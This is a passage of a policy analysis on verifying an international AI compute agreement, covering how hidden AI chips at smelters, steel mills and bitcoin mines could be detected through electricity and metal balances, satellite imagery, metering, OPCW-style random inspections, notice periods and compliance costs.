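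A smelter is also poorly suited to such a short run. The metal in a pot solidifies if the current stops for more than a few hours, so to divert 120 MW temporarily, the owner would have to shut down about a quarter of the pots properly and restart them later, which takes weeks. A permanent diversion of 25 MW is easier to arrange and, as the table shows, harder to detect.

### Steel mills and bitcoin mines

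An electric-arc steel mill that averages 57 MW makes about a million tonnes of steel a year from somewhat more scrap. Its electricity use per tonne varies more than a smelter's, because operators also burn gas, inject oxygen and use scrap of different quality. An error of 10 per cent is a reasonable guess, but that would hide only about 6 MW, or 4,800 H100s, because the mill uses much less power than the smelter.

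The steel mill's load also follows a distinctive cycle, because its furnace draws a lot of power during a melt and very little while workers empty and refill it. Chips in a training run draw nearly constant power, so 25 MW of them would keep the site's load from falling to its usual low between melts. Readings every fifteen minutes would show this even if the yearly totals looked right. This test wouldn't work at a smelter, whose load is as flat as a data centre's.

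A bitcoin mine has no physical output to weigh. Its computers use electricity to guess at a mathematical puzzle, and they earn coins when a guess is right. The owner could show inspectors the coins, but coins carry no record of the building where they were earned, so he could have bought them or earned them at another mine. Bringing in coins, unlike bringing in 300,000 tonnes of aluminium, requires no ship. Bitcoin mines and ordinary data centres both resemble AI data centres in their load and waste heat, so remote checks can establish little more than whether the declared power is about right.

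At the other extreme, a closed smelter makes no metal and should use almost no electricity, so the analyst has no margin of error to allow for. Unused smelting capacity also represents a lot of power. *Aluminum*, a US Geological Survey summary (Merrill, 2026), estimates that the world's smelters made 74 million tonnes in 2025 and could have made 79.7 million. At 14 MWh a tonne, making the other 5.7 million tonnes would take about 9,000 MW, enough for 7.6 million H100s. Some of this capacity is at working plants, but some is at plants that have stopped, such as two American smelters idle since 2022 and 2024.

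### When other mills replace the lost output

Patel was right that national production figures would not reveal a conversion if other mills made up the lost metal. The conversion would probably not show up even if nobody replaced the metal. Diverting 120 MW to 100,000 H100s would reduce aluminium output by 75,000 tonnes a year, about 0.2 per cent of what China makes. Merrill's estimate of Chinese output in 2025 is 45 million tonnes, apparently rounded to the nearest million. The rounding alone could hide a loss of half a million tonnes, equivalent to 800 MW.

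A balance for each site is different. Suppose the 500 MW smelter diverts 120 MW to chips and the state builds a 120 MW smelter to replace the lost metal.

| | Electricity used | Aluminium expected | Aluminium made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old smelter before the diversion | 500 MW | 313,000 tonnes | 313,000 tonnes |
| Old smelter after the diversion | 500 MW | 313,000 tonnes | 238,000 tonnes |
| New smelter | 120 MW | 75,000 tonnes | 75,000 tonnes |
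| Both smelters after the diversion | 620 MW | 388,000 tonnes | 313,000 tonnes |

Total output is the same as before, so a country-wide figure for aluminium does not reveal that the old smelter's output is 24 per cent short. The new smelter's output cannot make up for this shortfall, because the new smelter needs its own electricity to produce it. This is the strongest reason for requiring a separate declaration for each site.

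A state could try to move the shortfall to the new smelter by carrying that smelter's metal to the old one, about eight lorryloads a day, and sending some of the old smelter's alumina back. The old smelter's books would then balance, but the new one would be drawing 120 MW with no recorded output to explain it. Leaving the new smelter off the list would break the agreement under any threshold up to 100 MW.

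The state would be safer taking a little power from many sites. China's 45 million tonnes of aluminium is the output of about 144 smelters of 500 MW, and if each hid 25 MW, the total would be 3,600 MW. No single smelter's balance would look wrong, but the sum would, because honest errors go in both directions and partly cancel. If 25 MW is the typical error at each site and the errors are independent, the typical error for all 144 together is 25 × √144, or 300 MW. A shortfall of 3,600 MW would be 12 times that.

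If the verifying body has assumed too high a consumption for every Chinese plant, the errors add up instead of cancelling, and the total isn't useful. A state that used only ten smelters would also hide 250 MW, which is within the range of ordinary error. But its chips would be split into ten clusters of 21,000 at different sites, so a training run across them would face networking problems and require more accomplices.

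Replacing output on the scale Patel had in mind would also be slow. His 5-gigawatt mill would make about 3.1 million tonnes a year. Merrill estimates that China's smelting capacity at the end of 2025 was 45 million tonnes, the same as its output, so China had no idle smelters to switch on. It would have had to import the metal or build the equivalent of six 500,000-tonne smelters like the one due to open in Indonesia at the end of 2025.

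### What satellites have found so far

Unlike the material balance, satellite images do not rely on figures that the state supplies, and satellites can photograph any site without permission. Scher and Thiergart warn that the images may not distinguish data centres from other industrial buildings, and suggest cooling equipment as the main clue. Chips turn practically all their electricity into heat. Epoch AI explains that AI chips sit too close together for fans blowing air out through the walls to remove this heat, so the equipment that gets rid of it has to stand outdoors.

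The most encouraging result comes from Joshua Clymer's 2025 data-centre classifier, the program behind the 10 MW limit for satellites. It found every data centre above that size in its sample, but Koopmanschap and Barten, who report the result, do not say how many there were, and finding five out of five would be much weaker evidence than finding 500 out of 500. They also do not give the rate of false alarms. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1 per cent of a million industrial buildings, it would produce 10,000 false leads, several times the likely number of real data centres above 10 MW.

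Koopmanschap and Barten also give a physical reason why the result might hold. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but usually needs cooling towers or large chillers. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual.

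Human analysts have achieved wider coverage. Epoch AI keeps a public database of large AI data centres, and its *Methodology* estimates that the database included 46 per cent of the world's AI computing on 3 December 2026, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent. The estimate was 15 per cent in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The analysts mostly start from news, permits, tips and company announcements, which a secret site would not make. They then use satellite pictures to confirm and measure what they have found. They acknowledge that many data centres below 100 MW may be missing.

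Once the analysts have identified a site, they count its cooling units and fans to estimate its power. At a Google data centre in Omaha, seven cooling towers implied a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch AI expects its estimates of computing load to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 per cent of the time. Mistaking the type of equipment can cause large errors. Treating the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin as cooling towers gave an estimate of 1.5 GW, far too much for the building. Standard Amazon buildings have no obvious outdoor cooling, yet they can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

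The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, published in 2026, tested what satellite images add at two sites whose locations were already known. At Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, the developer Khazna announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures of a 100 MW data centre were complete. An image from 3 April shows that builders had not finished the foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. At xAI's Colossus in Memphis, the study identified the substations, gas turbines and cooling equipment. It reported an estimate of 200 to 500 MW for the site's power, based on Epoch AI's method, compared with a published figure of 300 MW.

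The study concludes that ordinary satellite pictures are good for following the construction of data centres but poorly suited to finding data centres whose locations are unknown. Smaller data centres inside existing buildings may show none of the usual signs. The study covered two sites, which is too few to establish how often the method works, but its conclusion agrees with Epoch AI's experience.

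### Computers inside an old smelting hall

None of this work tested whether a data centre hidden in a smelter could be detected. Epoch AI looks for outdoor cooling, rows of backup generators and a substation together. A smelter already has a substation. Training programs save their progress regularly, so a violator willing to lose some work when the power fails can do without the generators. Outdoor cooling is then the only one of the three features left to look for.

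There may be little cooling equipment to see. Each tower at the Omaha data centre can remove about 30 MW of heat, so a single tower with two large fans could cool 21,000 H100s. The tower would attract attention beside a 2,000-square-metre building in a field, but it could easily pass for part of the works at a smelter covering a square kilometre, where the casting house may have its own cooling towers. A plant on a river could also discharge warm water and need no tower.

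Colossus is a partial counterexample. xAI built it in a former appliance factory, and the new substations, turbines and cooling equipment are plainly visible in the pictures. But Colossus draws 300 MW, xAI did not try to hide it, and no working factory remained around it. The case suggests that satellite images would reveal the conversion of an entire smelter, but leaves open whether they would reveal the conversion of one warehouse.

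A use-neutral declaration would make satellite checks more likely to succeed. Satellites are better at showing how a known site changes than at finding new sites, and the declaration would give analysts each site's location and boundary and the stated use of every building. Analysts could order pictures when the agreement takes effect and compare them with later ones. They could then look for changes that don't fit a building's stated use, such as a cooling tower added to a storage shed, without having to decide whether the building looks like a data centre.

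Heat may be a better clue than shape. Scher and Thiergart propose infrared images because data centres stay at nearly the same temperature day and night. A working smelter also stays hot around the clock, and its pots lose roughly half their electricity as heat, or about 250 MW at a 500 MW plant. A 25 MW cluster at the same site would add a tenth as much heat. Analysts would need images sharp enough to separate the buildings to notice a supposedly unheated warehouse that stays warm all night.

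Detailed thermal images are becoming available. DataCentreNews UK reports that the British company SatVu launched a satellite in March 2026 that can distinguish heat sources 3.5 metres apart, and that it hopes to offer up to 20 passes a day with a larger fleet. The more frequent passes are still only a plan, from a company with images to sell, and the Federation of American Scientists leaves thermal imaging of data centres to future research. Thermal images would be most convincing at a closed smelter, because every building there should be cold.

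### Who keeps the electricity records

The balance also needs an electricity figure from someone other than the site's owner. The utility or grid operator supplying the site usually has one, because it meters the connection for billing. In May 2025, the local utility in Memphis said that xAI was receiving 150 MW, with 8 MW coming through an old substation and 142 MW through a new one, and that another 150 MW would follow. The federation's study had estimated the third substation's capacity by comparing its size with the second's, and the utility's figure agreed with that estimate.

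A verifying body could not expect such openness everywhere. Koopmanschap and Barten note that power monitoring depends on the utility's cooperation. Where the government owns both the grid company and the smelter, the grid company's records are not independent of the smelter's, and officials could change both.

A state that diverts 25 MW inside the smelter would have good reason to falsify the meter readings. The meter at the smelter's gate would still read 500 MW, which is more than the aluminium output accounts for. The state could explain the difference by declaring 15,600 tonnes of aluminium it never made, but it would then have to fake shipping records and account for about 30,000 tonnes of alumina that nobody used. It would be easier to report 475 MW instead of 500, which takes a change to some database entries.

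National totals would not expose that change, because China's average load is about 1,080 GW, more than 40,000 times the missing amount. The upstream substation's records might expose it, since the power entering a substation should equal the power leaving it. But grids normally lose several per cent of their electricity in wires and transformers. On a regional network carrying 10 GW, a missing 25 MW is 0.25 per cent, which the state could attribute to these losses.

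The utility's records also leave out any power that a smelter generates for itself. The International Aluminium Institute collects power data directly from smelters because private power stations often make their supply quite different from the national grid's. An analyst would have to estimate self-generated power from the fuel burned. A coal-fired station producing 500 MW burns roughly 1.8 million tonnes a year, and the energy in a tonne of coal can easily vary by more than 5 per cent, so the fuel balance would be less precise than the metal balance.

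The verifying body could avoid relying on the utility by fitting its own sealed meters to the incoming lines and generators. A second set on the cables to the smelting halls would help even more, because it would separate the halls' consumption from the rest of the site's. At the invented smelter, everything outside the halls uses 20 MW. An extra 25 MW in a warehouse is only about 5 per cent of the site's total, but it would more than double the load outside the halls, and uncertainty about the chemistry of aluminium could not explain that increase. The only remaining place to hide chips would be inside a smelting hall, on the same supply as the pots, where the meters would count their consumption as smelting.

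## Choosing which declared sites to inspect

Cross-checks can show that a smelter's electricity use does not match its metal output, but inspectors have to visit the site to find out whether its warehouse is full of chips. They could visit only a small share of declared sites each year, so the chance of catching a converted site depends heavily on how the verifying body chooses which ones to inspect. The OPCW has been choosing which "other chemical production facilities" (OCPFs) to inspect since 2000.

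### How the OPCW picks factories

An OCPF is open to routine inspection if it made more than 200 tonnes of the relevant chemicals in the previous year. Under Part IX of the Verification Annex, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the OPCW must choose among these sites at random, weighted for a fair geographical spread and for what it knows about each site. Proposals from member states may also count, on a basis the members were to agree later. No site receives more than two of these inspections a year. The state gets at least 120 hours' notice, and inspectors may stay for up to 24 hours unless the state agrees to more.

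Part IX also limits the visits to each country, so a site is less likely to be inspected if its country has many others. A state can receive three visits a year plus 5 per cent of the number of OCPFs and Schedule 3 sites it has declared, up to 20. A country with 60 such sites can receive six visits, which gives each site a chance of up to 10 per cent. India declared 642 sites in the two classes for 2023, so the limit of 20 gave each a chance of at most 3 per cent. In China, which had at least 1,211 in 2014, the chance was below 2 per cent.

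In 2025 the OPCW carried out 200 industrial inspections in 39 countries, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). They covered 130 OCPFs, 49 Schedule 2 sites, 11 Schedule 1 sites and 10 Schedule 3 sites. The OPCW cut its yearly target from 241 during the COVID-19 pandemic and has been raising it in steps, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025). In a November 2025 budget decision, its members approved 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027 (OPCW, 2025). By March 2026 the Director-General was warning that travel costs, poor security and restrictions in several countries might keep inspectors from completing that year's plan.

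A computer program scores each OCPF for relevance. Within each country, it sorts the factories that inspectors have not yet visited into three equal pools by score, and about 70 per cent of all visits go to the top pools. OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023) assesses the results using a plan of 162 visits for 2022, although that year's budget covered only 110. High-relevance factories made up 22 per cent of the sites open to inspection and received 40 per cent of the planned visits, so each was about 2.4 times as likely to be on the plan as any other factory.

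The same figures support the complaint that inspectors spend too much time at plants of little interest. Within the top pools, the score had almost no effect on which sites the program chose. Low-relevance factories were 14 per cent of the sites there but received 25 per cent of the planned visits. This is probably because of geography, since the program has to spread visits among countries, and even a country whose most relevant factory makes vinegar has a top pool. Spreading visits this way may be justified in a system that avoids singling anyone out, but it leaves fewer visits for more relevant plants.

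OPCW inspectors asked for better paperwork in more than half of their 2024 inspections. The OPCW had completed 4,891 industrial inspections by August 2025, according to its *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). But a special team found the gaps in Syria's declaration through questions and visits, not through random checks of the country's chemical plants. Most factory operators are presumably honest, so the inspection results are a poor guide to how often inspectors would catch a dishonest one, and calculating the odds is more useful.

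### The odds of finding one converted site

Suppose that states have declared 5,000 sites, roughly the number that a power threshold between 20 and 50 MW would produce. One of them is a smelter that has secretly installed AI chips. The verifying body makes 240 visits a year, about the OPCW's target for all its industrial inspections, and picks the sites purely at random. Its chance of visiting the converted smelter in a given year is:

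240 ÷ 5,000 = 4.8%

If it makes a fresh draw each year, the chance over five years is:

1 − (1 − 0.048)^5 ≈ 22%

The chance would not reach one half until the fifteenth year. The next table repeats the calculation using the earlier estimates of list length for thresholds of 10 MW and 100 MW.

| Declared sites | Chance in one year | Chance over five years | Yearly visits needed for a 50% chance over five years |
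|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 (threshold of 10 MW) | 1.6% | 8% | 1,940 |
| 5,000 | 4.8% | 22% | 650 |
| 2,000 (threshold of 100 MW) | 12% | 47% | 260 |

More visits would help, but they take a lot of staff time. According to OPCW figures, 137 OCPF inspections in 2024 took 1,141 inspector-days, or 8.3 each. At that rate, 650 visits would take about 5,400 inspector-days, roughly 50% more than the OPCW spent on all its inspections that year.

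The calculation also assumes that the chips stay at the smelter all year. If the owner installed them, trained a model for three months and took them away, inspectors would make only 60 visits in that time, and the chance of finding the chips would drop to 1.2 per cent. The duty to report conversions would help, because inspectors could still find unreported cables and cooling, which usually stay after the chips have gone.

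Copying the Convention's limit of 20 visits per country a year would sharply reduce these odds where they matter most, in China, which probably has about half of all large industrial sites. If 2,500 of the 5,000 declared sites were there, each would have a 0.8 per cent chance of a visit in a given year, or 4 per cent over five years. Drafters could keep the Convention's formula of three visits plus 5 per cent of declared sites but drop the fixed maximum. China could then receive up to 128 visits a year, slightly more than its proportional share of the 240.

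An AI agreement should also avoid exempting some declared sites from inspection, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. NACWC's *Thresholds* notes that the Convention's threshold for inspection is generally ten times its threshold for declaration. If an AI agreement required declarations at 10 MW but allowed routine visits only above 100 MW, violators would know they could put up to 83,000 H100s at a site without expecting an inspector.

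### Sending inspectors to suspicious sites

Inspectors can do better than chance if cross-checks against production, grid and satellite records suggest where to look. Suppose those checks flag 200 of the 5,000 sites, and the verifying body sends 120 of its 240 visits to the flagged sites and spreads the other 120 over the remaining 4,800. The converted smelter then has a 60 per cent chance of a visit that year (120 ÷ 200) if it is among the flagged sites, and a 2.5 per cent chance (120 ÷ 4,800) if it is not.

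The overall chance depends on how often the cross-checks flag a real conversion. If they flag a share *q* of conversions, it is:

0.60 × q + 0.025 × (1 − q)

This equals the 4.8 per cent from a purely random draw when *q* is 4 per cent. The checks flag 200 sites, or 4 per cent of the total, and picking 200 sites at random would also include 4 per cent of the conversions on average. So in any one year, flagging is worthwhile as long as the checks are better than guesswork.

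| Share of conversions that the checks flag | Chance of a visit in one year | Chance over five years, with the same 200 sites flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% | 12% |
| 4% | 4.8% | 15% |
| 10% | 8% | 21% |
| 25% | 17% | 34% |
| 50% | 31% | 55% |
| 75% | 46% | 77% |
| Purely random visits, for comparison | 4.8% | 22% |

If the same 200 sites stay flagged for five years, the share of conversions that the checks must flag to do better than random visits rises to about 11 per cent, because inspectors keep returning to sites they have already cleared. The verifying body can avoid most of this waste by removing a site's flag after a clean visit and restoring it only if new evidence appears.

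Nobody knows what *q* would be in practice. It would probably be high for a closed smelter that starts drawing 120 MW, but it would be low for a bitcoin mine or a working smelter that diverts only 25 MW. A careful violator would choose a case that the checks are bad at catching. A well-informed violator would therefore face the 2.5 per cent chance in the table's top row, and putting more visits into flagged sites would reduce that chance further. Reserving about half the visits for random draws seems a reasonable compromise.

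A flagged site would be 24 times as likely to be inspected as an unflagged one, compared with 2.4 times for the OPCW's high-relevance factories. States would want to know why inspectors kept coming to certain plants, but the verifying body would have to refuse to tell them, because a list of flagged sites would show violators which tricks had worked.

The OPCW also makes repeat visits rare. Some states objected to frequent inspections of the same factories, so in 2019 it made recently visited sites less likely to be selected again. Only 16 of the 162 visits in the 2022 plan were to factories that had been inspected before. Under an AI agreement, this approach would encourage a smelter's operator to start a conversion the week after inspectors left, because another visit soon would be unlikely. Every site should go back into the draw immediately after an inspection, even if some companies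 are then inspected two years in a row.

### When several sites are converted

A state that splits its chips among several declared sites gives inspectors more chances to find them. Finding one should be enough to expose the scheme, because inspectors would then look closely at the others. For random visits, a close approximation to the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − d × n ÷ N)^(m × t)

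Here *N* is the number of declared sites, *n* the number of visits a year, *m* the number of converted sites, *t* the number of years, and *d* the chance that inspectors who visit a converted site notice the chips. The earlier calculations set this chance at 100%. The table uses 5,000 sites and 240 visits a year.

| Converted sites | One year, chips always noticed | Five years, chips always noticed | Five years, chips noticed half the time |
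|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 22% | 11% |
| 5 | 22% | 71% | 46% |
| 10 | 39% | 91% | 70% |
| 20 | 63% | 99% | 91% |

Random inspections partly make up for a weakness of the material balance. Ten smelters that each divert 25 MW can stay within the balance's margin of error, but inspectors visiting sites at random would have about a two-in-five chance of reaching at least one of them in the first year. A violator therefore has to choose between one large diversion, which the balance may reveal, and many small ones, which inspectors are more likely to come across.

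The last column shows that halving the chance that inspectors notice the chips during a visit does as much harm as halving the number of visits. Its figures hold only if each visit is a fresh chance to notice the chips. If the state can keep inspectors out of the same warehouse every time, ten visits are no more likely to find the chips than one.

### What inspectors need to see

Inspectors visiting a smelter, steel mill or other industrial site have to establish that it has no computing equipment beyond what the state has declared. This takes less time than an inspection for chemical weapons. According to *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide for British companies from the UK National Authority for the Convention (UKNA), two to four inspectors usually visit a chemical plant, or up to six if they plan to take samples. They know little or nothing about the plant beforehand,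 so the company briefs them for up to three hours. They may tour the site before agreeing an inspection plan, and they then examine the plants and the company's records. They have up to another 24 hours to write their report.

Chemical samples can also take weeks to analyse. OPCW experts took samples at a suspected weapons site in Syria in January 2026 but had to send them to outside laboratories, and the results were still pending in March. By contrast, an inspector can recognise a server room immediately by its rows of racks, thick bundles of cable and fans loud enough to make conversation difficult. A smelting hall has a line of pots at about 960°C.

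Bitcoin mines and ordinary data centres take longer to inspect, because inspectors have to tell different kinds of computer apart. Most mining machines are metal boxes little bigger than a shoebox, with chips that can only mine, and they need only a slow network connection. AI servers are larger and have fast links to one another. Inspectors could pick racks at random and have the operator open them. If a tenth of the racks held AI chips, checking 30 would give a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one that did. Inspectors should still walk through every hall, since an operator would probably keep the AI servers together.

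Partial conversions are the main reason inspectors must have access to every building on a site. The hypothetical 500 MW smelter uses four of its thirteen buildings for production. Suppose its owner has put 21,000 H100s, drawing 25 MW, in one of the other nine. Inspectors who see only the production buildings will never find them. If they may also choose three of the nine at random, they have a one-in-three chance of finding the chips, and the chance of catching this smelter in a given year falls from 4.8 per cent to 1.6 per cent.

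Inspectors would do better to choose buildings by their electricity supply than by floor area alone. Ten of Nvidia's Blackwell racks would fit in a room the size of a classroom, yet they draw about 1 MW, the level at which a conversion would require notice. Inspectors could start at the substation, trace every cable that can carry more than 1 MW, and enter whatever building it leads to, as well as every other large building on the site. They would also have to walk the length of the smelting halls, since meters cannot rule out chips there.

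All of this fits within the Convention's 24 hours. Two pairs of inspectors could split the thirteen buildings between them, spend half an hour in each, and finish in less than four hours. The declaration's site map would let them begin without a long briefing. A larger site, such as a steelworks, may have a hundred buildings, which would take the same team about 25 hours.

Inspectors could also interview staff. Baker and colleagues list interviews as a separate verification method. They describe it as fairly simple and say it has precedents, but that it depends on whether accomplices can lie convincingly. A smelter employs hundreds of people who would have no part in the scheme. An electrician might not know what is in the old warehouse, but he would know that it had received a new cable and that he was no longer allowed inside.

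### How much warning to give

Five days' notice, the rule for OCPFs, is too long for a site that may be hiding chips. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so 21,000 chips would weigh roughly 340 tonnes and fit in fewer than twenty lorries. A hundred workers could probably unplug and load them in three or four days. The cables, transformers and cooling would take much longer to remove, so inspectors might still find them in an empty hall. The equipment would be good evidence of an unreported conversion, but inspectors would not know how many chips there had been or where they had gone.

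If inspectors are slow to arrive, the items they came to inspect may be gone, as happened recently in Syria. In August 2025, experts from the fallen government's weapons programme told the OPCW of 75 undeclared cylinders at a base near Aleppo. The OPCW advised the new authorities to leave them in place, but poor security delayed the visit until 27 January 2026. By then the cylinders were gone. The OPCW reports, citing Syrian officials, that someone removed them on 24 December and reportedly destroyed them at a scrapyard. The new authorities were cooperating with the inspectors and have opened an investigation.

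The Convention already allows shorter notice for more sensitive sites. It requires 48 hours for Schedule 2 sites and, for Schedule 1 sites, 24 hours before inspectors reach the country. An AI agreement could set 24 hours for every declared site. Such short notice would disrupt a smelter less than a laboratory, because a smelter runs day and night and does not have to stop work when inspectors walk past.

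### Challenge inspections

Only a challenge inspection can reach a site that a state has left off its list. Under the Convention, the inspected state cannot refuse a challenge inspection, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote to stop it. UKNA tells companies to expect only 12 hours' notice and a larger team working around the clock for up to 84 hours.

According to the OPCW, no state had requested a challenge inspection by October 2025, more than 28 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. The Director-General's statement of March 2026 reviews the disputes over Syria, Ukraine and Sudan and mentions no challenge inspection. The OPCW still holds practice challenge inspections.

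The OPCW does not explain why nobody has used this power, but recent disputes suggest one reason is that governments prefer milder steps. In 2025 Benin, Chad and Mauritania asked Sudan, through the Executive Council, to answer allegations that chemical weapons had been used in its civil war. They had raised the matter before the council's July session, and the two sides were still exchanging views in March 2026. OPCW staff could not step in because they have no authority to open a case themselves. Ukraine invited experts to its own territory to help identify chemicals from the battlefield, which did not require a formal charge against Russia.

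A government that requests a challenge inspection has to name a place and a suspicion, which may reveal how its spies work. If inspectors find nothing, the government has embarrassed itself and helped to clear the other side, which may respond with its own request. Each year without a challenge inspection probably makes requesting one harder, since the first in the Convention's history would be a diplomatic event whatever it found. Governments may also have made no requests because the threat of inspection has deterred violations, or because none has had good enough evidence about a particular site. The record is not enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

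The version of MIRI's draft AI agreement on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website would remove one of these obstacles. The verifying body's own analysts can bring a suspicious site to its Executive Council, so no state has to act as the accuser. While the inspected state prepares to give access, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it, which would make it much harder to remove the chips.

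But the draft reverses the Convention's voting rule. A majority of the council must approve each inspection, so a council split evenly between two blocs would stop an inspection that would proceed under the Convention. Both the inspected state and the requesting state must also approve the inspectors. The draft tells the verifying body to keep lists of approved inspectors, which should prevent last-minute objections unless states have kept the lists very short.

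For declared sites, a routine right to visit avoids most of these difficulties. Suppose that a foreign intelligence service sees lorries delivering servers to a smelter. It can tell the verifying body privately, and the body can make the smelter more likely to come up in the next draw. The smelter then receives the same notice as every other site on that month's schedule. Its government may guess the reason, but nobody has accused it of anything, and if inspectors find only furnaces, nobody has to apologise. A clause for this might read:

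> The verifying body shall select declared sites for routine inspection by a weighted random draw and keep the weights confidential. Every declared site shall have at least a 2 per cent chance of selection each year. Each party shall admit inspectors to every building on the site within 24 hours of notice. A refusal is a violation of this agreement.

On a list of 5,000 sites, the 2 per cent minimum takes up 100 of the 240 visits and leaves 140 for suspicious sites. A list of 15,000 would need 300 visits for the minimum alone, so the verifying body would have to hire more inspectors or accept a lower percentage. The last sentence follows Baker and colleagues' suggestion that an agreement can treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation of procedure. Without that sentence, a state could turn inspectors away from a converted smelter and argue for months about whether it had broken any rule.

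States could abuse confidential tips, for instance by using them to send inspectors repeatedly to a competitor's smelters. The Convention's limit of two routine visits a year to any site would restrict this, and the verifying body could give less weight to tips from a government whose earlier ones had led to no findings.

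## Secrecy, sovereignty and the cost of complying

Most companies on the list would own no AI chips and would gain nothing from the agreement. They would still have to fill in forms, reveal production figures and let foreign inspectors into their warehouses. Governments would worry mainly about war and weapons plants.

### What compliance would cost

A use-neutral declaration would cover perhaps 5,000 sites at a threshold between 20 and 50 MW, and about 15,000 at 10 MW. An aluminium company could fairly object to paying compliance costs for a problem that AI developers created.

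US agencies must estimate how much time each new form will take. Surveys by the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistical agency, are the closest guides to how long a declaration would take. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the agency expects 1,400 data centres to spend 12,200 hours a year on a proposed form. That is 8.7 hours per data centre, which would cost $827 at the official rate of $94.94 an hour. A planned survey of 4,500 factories, with about 60 questions, would take each factory less than two hours, according to the figures in PolicyRisk's *EIA Rolls Out Annual Factory Energy Use Survey*.

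The table below uses the higher figure for the yearly declaration. The other inputs are guesses: two hours for each monthly report on electricity and output, 200 hours of company time to host an inspection, and $2,000 for each day an inspector works, including travel. As in the earlier inspection estimates, inspectors visit 4.8 per cent of sites a year, and each visit takes 8.3 inspector-days.

| Yearly cost | Average per site | 5,000 sites | 15,000 sites |
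|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly declaration | $827 | $4.1 million | $12.4 million |
| Monthly reports | $2,279 | $11.4 million | $34.2 million |
| Hosting inspections | $911 | $4.6 million | $13.7 million |
| Inspectors' work and travel | $797 | $4.0 million | $12.0 million |
| Total | $4,814 | $24 million | $72 million |

A plant that draws 10 MW all year pays about $5.3 million for electricity at 6 cents a kilowatt-hour, so complying would add less than 0.1 per cent to its bill. Agencies have some reason to keep their estimates low, but even five times the estimated cost would be under half a per cent of the bill. The estimate uses American wages, so it probably overstates the cost in China, which has about half the sites.

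Sealed meters could cost far more than the paperwork. If a set cost $100,000 to install, equipping 5,000 sites would cost $500 million, about as much as everything else in the table over twenty years. It would make sense to install them only where they would be most useful, such as at the largest smelters.

Governments can also reduce companies' paperwork. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *The Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook* (2025) includes a "No Changes" form for American sites that make ordinary organic chemicals. A smelter could use a similar form to confirm that its buildings and tenants had not changed, and report only new electricity and output figures.

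None of this addresses the complaint about fairness, but a levy on AI developers would. They could afford the $24 million, which is less than 1 per cent of the price of 100,000 H100s.

### Trade secrets

A competitor who knew how much electricity a smelter used per tonne could estimate its production costs. At $40 a megawatt-hour, a smelter that needs 13.3 MWh a tonne instead of 14 saves $28 a tonne, or almost $9 million a year on 313,000 tonnes. Commodity traders would value the monthly figures too, since they could use them to learn that a big smelter had cut production before the rest of the market found out.

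The Chemical Weapons Convention has an annex on confidential information. The OPCW sorts what it receives into three classes (Restricted, Protected and Highly Protected) according to how much harm disclosure could do. The state that supplies the information proposes the class. OPCW staff see only what their work requires and sign secrecy agreements that bind them for five years after they leave.

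An AI agreement could classify a smelter's location and stated use as Restricted, its yearly electricity consumption and output as Protected, and its monthly figures and building plans as Highly Protected.

Other governments may pose a bigger risk to confidential information than the inspectors do. The Bureau of Industry and Security tells American companies that their declarations, including confidential business information, go to the OPCW, and that the OPCW gives certain types of information to other member states on request. Some of those states own companies in the same industries. An AI agreement could let other governments see only each site's location, use and capacity. They would then be unable to check for themselves whether a smelter's electricity use matched its metal output, and would have to trust the verifying body's calculations.

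The OPCW's security record is mixed. In 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian military intelligence officers who had tried to break into the OPCW's wireless network from a car parked nearby. In 2019 internal documents leaked from its investigation of an attack in Douma, Syria, and an OPCW inquiry found that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality. Neither case involved factory data, and no company appears to have shown publicly that the OPCW lost its trade secrets. That is only mildly reassuring, because companies don't always discover such thefts and may keep quiet when they do.

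During a visit, companies can protect secrets through managed access, meaning agreed limits on what inspectors may see. The Convention's rules for challenge inspections let the host remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and displays, log off computers, and limit chemical analysis to testing whether particular substances are present. The host can also limit inspectors to a sample of buildings, which the inspectors choose. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern another way.

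Most of these limits would not hinder inspectors at a smelter, since they are only looking for servers. But inspecting only a sample of buildings could miss the servers, because the operator may have converted just one building. Drafters could instead let the company keep inspectors out of any room whose supply cable cannot carry much power, as long as all the closed rooms together could draw no more than 1 MW. Without the combined limit, an operator could split an 18 MW cluster among twenty closed rooms.

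Managed access works less well at data centres and bitcoin mines, where the operator may want to keep the computers themselves secret. Inspectors can still identify the chips without reading any data.

### The bitcoin miners who sued

Companies can defeat a reporting rule in court before inspections begin. In January 2024 the EIA announced a mandatory emergency survey that would make bitcoin miners report their energy use for the first time. It covered 82 companies (Rowe 2024, *Texas Bitcoin miner sues feds over energy survey*). The Sierra Club (2024), an environmental group, supported the survey, arguing that grid operators lacked the data to plan for a new kind of load.

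On 22 February the mining company Riot Platforms and a trade association, the Texas Blockchain Council, sued the Energy Department, the EIA and the White House budget office. Baker McKenzie's *To end a lawsuit, Department of Energy agrees to halt its survey* (2024) quotes their complaint about "invasive government data collection". The budget office had let the EIA skip the usual public consultation. The plaintiffs' law firm, Gray Reed (2024), argued that the law required the agency to show that skipping it would prevent public harm, and that the agency had not done so. The council also objected to the criminal penalties and to the EIA's plan to publish the data, according to Disruption Banking's *U.S. Department of Energy and Energy Information Administration agree to discontinue survey* (2024).

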